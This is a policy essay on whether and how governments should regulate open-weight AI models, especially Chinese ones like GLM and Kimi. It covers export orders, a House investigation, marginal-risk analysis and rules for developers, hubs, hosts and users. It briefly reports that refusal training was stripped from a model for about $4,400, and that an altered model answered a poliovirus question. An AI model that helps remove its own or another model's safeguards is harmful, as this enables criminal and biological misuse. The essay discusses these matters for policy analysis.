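Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, spoke against export controls on open weights. Less than a year later, the same administration was considering restrictions.

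The US government first acted against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Lawfare, earlier US export controls on AI had covered chips, and no previous order had targeted a model itself. The order was a letter issued under existing export rules, and the Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

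Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. The US government had just withdrawn an American model from every customer in the world, but it had no comparable way to withdraw a Chinese one.

Then, in July, Kimi K3 came out and approached the performance of leading American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of illicit "distillation" (training a model on another model's outputs). The industry responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it.

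Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement the company published. He argued that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would do nothing against criminals, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Opponents of a ban may have won more than they asked for. The administration has set up a voluntary and largely secret safety review for advanced models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models.

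### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced the results in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment.

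They found that the models were widespread and hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Chinese models received 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading hub.
- Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to significant use, and replacing one that was built into a larger system could take up to six months.
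- Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot AI, which the public learned only after an outside developer worked it out.

The origin of a well-known company's flagship model can go unnoticed, as it did with Cursor, so a regulator has little chance of tracing thousands of hobbyists' derivatives by reading their model cards.

On misuse, the chairs report that someone cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, and cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is one of the clearest known cases of an open model being used in a serious attack, though the chairs don't establish that anyone had removed the model's refusals.

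The chairs also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 can build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, so judging by this example, the lag has shrunk by a month at most. The models' current capabilities are more worrying than the length of the lag.

As Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports, the 12 recommendations include:

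- building American open models
- setting a standard for recording where a model came from
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

These measures would reduce dependence on China, which is the chairs' main concern. They would do much less about uncensored derivatives, because restrictions on federal contracts don't affect criminals, who can remove the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

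### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point out that nobody can take back published weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan writes that, until better rules exist, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Trained safeguards can't make up for this, because anyone can remove them. The $4,400 cost is trivial for an organised criminal group. This mattered less when open models were weak, but the best can now write working exploits, so a mistake about one release could do serious harm.

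Amodei's strongest argument rests on his fear that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers. He therefore wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

MacCarthy goes further and wants to ban models that fail such tests. He answers the objection that criminals would get them anyway by saying that people make the same argument against gun control, and that driving a dangerous model underground would still keep it from most ordinary users. That is a fair point about casual misuse, but it is less convincing for a well-organised attacker, who needs only one copy.

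Testing could seem pointless if people can remove the safeguards after the model passes. Requiring tests of an altered copy, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, answers this objection better than MacCarthy's reply that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. His comparison is weak because closed models are fine-tuned on the provider's computers, where the provider can watch for attempts to remove safeguards.

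### The case for openness

The industry letter concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But its signatories argue that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that a closed developer might miss or hide.

The July attack on Hugging Face supports the first of these claims. The company's security team used a Chinese model after closed providers refused the work. Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, says the team had no other option. That is too strong, since the team could have chosen an American open model, but a ban on Chinese weights would have removed the model it preferred.

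The signatories' other arguments concern economics and privacy. Open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers leave a provider whose prices or rules they dislike. *Responsibility follows control* argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data instead of depending on a handful of providers. But open weights give Europe less independence than these arguments suggest, because few strong open models originate there. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that relying uncritically on Chinese models "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

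In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for American open models on safety grounds. He argues that if the United States abandoned open models, people around the world would use Chinese ones, with whatever safeguards Chinese developers chose. He wants the US government instead to commit tens of billions of dollars to paying American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also thinks China would take American proposals for joint rules more seriously if the rules bound American open models too. His plan's weakness is that it depends on safeguards that survive alteration, and nobody has yet built one that reliably does.

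Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Venice.ai, another signatory, sells access to an uncensored model. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. Still, the two positions are closer than the quarrel suggested. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms, while Amodei opposes a ban and wants tests to determine which models are dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before release or a regulator should have to show that it is harmful.

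### Marginal risk and a GLM derivative

Most of these arguments depend on marginal risk, the extra danger that a model creates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst picks a specific threat and estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add and considers how easily people could defend against the added risk. They found that the research on most kinds of misuse was too thin for this assessment.

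For an uncensored derivative of GLM-5.3, the answer depends on who is using it and what they would use otherwise:

| User | Best alternative | What the derivative probably adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal building exploits | The official GLM-5.3, which rarely refuses this work | Almost nothing |
| Novice making openly malicious requests | The official model with a jailbreak | Convenience and fewer refusals |
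| Novice seeking help with a biological weapon | Internet searches, and official models that refuse some questions | Unknown, possibly a lot |
| Government hacking unit | Its own staff, tools and altered models | Almost nothing |

The conclusion can reverse depending on what the derivative is compared with. It adds little to an exploit builder's abilities compared with the official GLM-5.3. It adds far more compared with a world in which Z.ai had never published the weights, but most of that added risk comes from the original release rather than the removal of refusals, so a law against derivatives would leave most of it in place.

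Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* points out that researchers can already find on their own many of the bugs that models like Mythos find. This lowers the marginal risk from skilled attackers more than from novices, who couldn't find those bugs themselves.

Biological risk is the hardest to assess. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The anecdote doesn't show that the answer was correct or more useful than a library book.

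The marginal risk of any one derivative is also temporary. Once someone publishes a stronger open model, GLM-5.3 adds little for anyone who can run it. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, attackers might have waited only a few months for an equivalent, judging by the usual lag between closed and open models. Those months would help defenders much more against hacking than against biological threats.

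This reasoning can justify almost any release if regulators compare each model only with the previous one. Each model may be just slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger keeps rising. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do without an AI model.

### Rules for developers

Only the developer can prevent a release, so rules that apply before publication can achieve the most. Governments could require tests, demand a delay or forbid the release of a model that fails its tests.

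Each government can easily enforce such rules only against its own companies. The US could bind Meta or OpenAI, but Z.ai has kept releasing flagship models despite being on the Entity List. The EU claims authority over any developer that supplies its market, and a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative there. If the developer ignored the rules, the EU could fine it and try to keep European businesses from using the model, but the weights would still be on the internet.

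MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market. Z.ai would then have a reason to comply if it wants paying American customers, but a company content to give its model away would have much less reason to.

Export controls on chips work indirectly, by making new models harder to train, so they don't affect models that already exist, such as GLM-5.3. The Commerce Department's November rule extends the controls to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are a more promising chokepoint than weights because smuggling a data centre's worth of hardware is much harder than copying a file.

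The US also restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, then loosened the rules in 1996. The Center for Data Innovation, quoted in CEPA's *Curbing Code*, says of the restrictions that there was "little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". A law against publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. *The Open Weight Paradox* states that American courts have consistently treated computer code as protected speech. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

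The Chinese government could restrict GLM releases more effectively than the US or the EU could, because it has direct authority over Z.ai. Amodei and MacCarthy therefore both see a need for cooperation with China, which they think is possible on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons.

### Rules for hubs and redistributors

Hugging Face is an American company, so US law can apply to every model it hosts, including one uploaded from another country under a false name. Regulators can target the hub much more easily than thousands of uploaders. MacCarthy relies on this point when he argues that a ban could work.

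Congress would probably have to pass a new law to restrict these models on hubs, since existing US law shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In the EU, hosting companies already have to deal with reports of illegal content, but an uncensored language model isn't illegal in itself, so a new rule would have to define which models are. Lawmakers, like the hubs, would have to choose between judging a model by its behaviour and judging it by its purpose. A ban on models made or advertised for crime would be easier to defend in court than a ban based on behaviour.

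A removal order would not bind ModelScope in China, so, like Hugging Face's own removals, it would mainly hinder casual users.

Redistributors would be hard to regulate directly, because most are pseudonymous accounts and a regulator might not know which country the owner lives in. In practice, the hub would have to enforce any duty placed on them. It could require accounts that convert models in bulk to record which model each copy was made from. It could also block new copies of a model it had removed, though matching checksums wouldn't be enough to identify them, because compression changes the file.

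### Rules for hosting companies

People who use a GLM-5.3 derivative often need to rent hardware from an identifiable company that holds their payment details. A government could require companies that sell access to uncensored models to check customers' identities, keep records or filter the worst requests. These duties would restore some of the protection that a closed model's provider offers. They would suit companies that run an altered model for customers better than companies that only rent out machines, because the latter can't see what a customer is running without inspecting private data.

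The Commerce Department's November rule shows that governments are willing to make data centres check their customers, although its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. An attacker could still rent from a company in a country with no such rule. Hosting rules also can't affect an 8-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, or a heavily compressed GLM-5.3 on an expensive desktop.

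### Rules for users

Governments can punish people who misuse a model. This doesn't restrict legitimate users, but it happens only after the harm and requires identifying and arresting the attacker, who may be abroad.

A possession offence would let the authorities act earlier. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, took this approach to models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The approach suits material with no legitimate use. Extending it to all uncensored language models would criminalise novelists and security researchers who use them, and the police would rarely discover a model on a private computer unless they had already seized the computer for another reason.

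Governments have the most control over their own purchases. The DeepSeek order can be enforced without China's cooperation or searches of people's homes, and the House chairs want similar limits on all Chinese models in federal work. Such rules can exclude more than intended. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft federal contract clause because it might exclude open-source AI. An agency also can't exclude DeepSeek derivatives unless its suppliers know which of their models are derivatives, and the Cursor case suggests that suppliers may not tell their customers.
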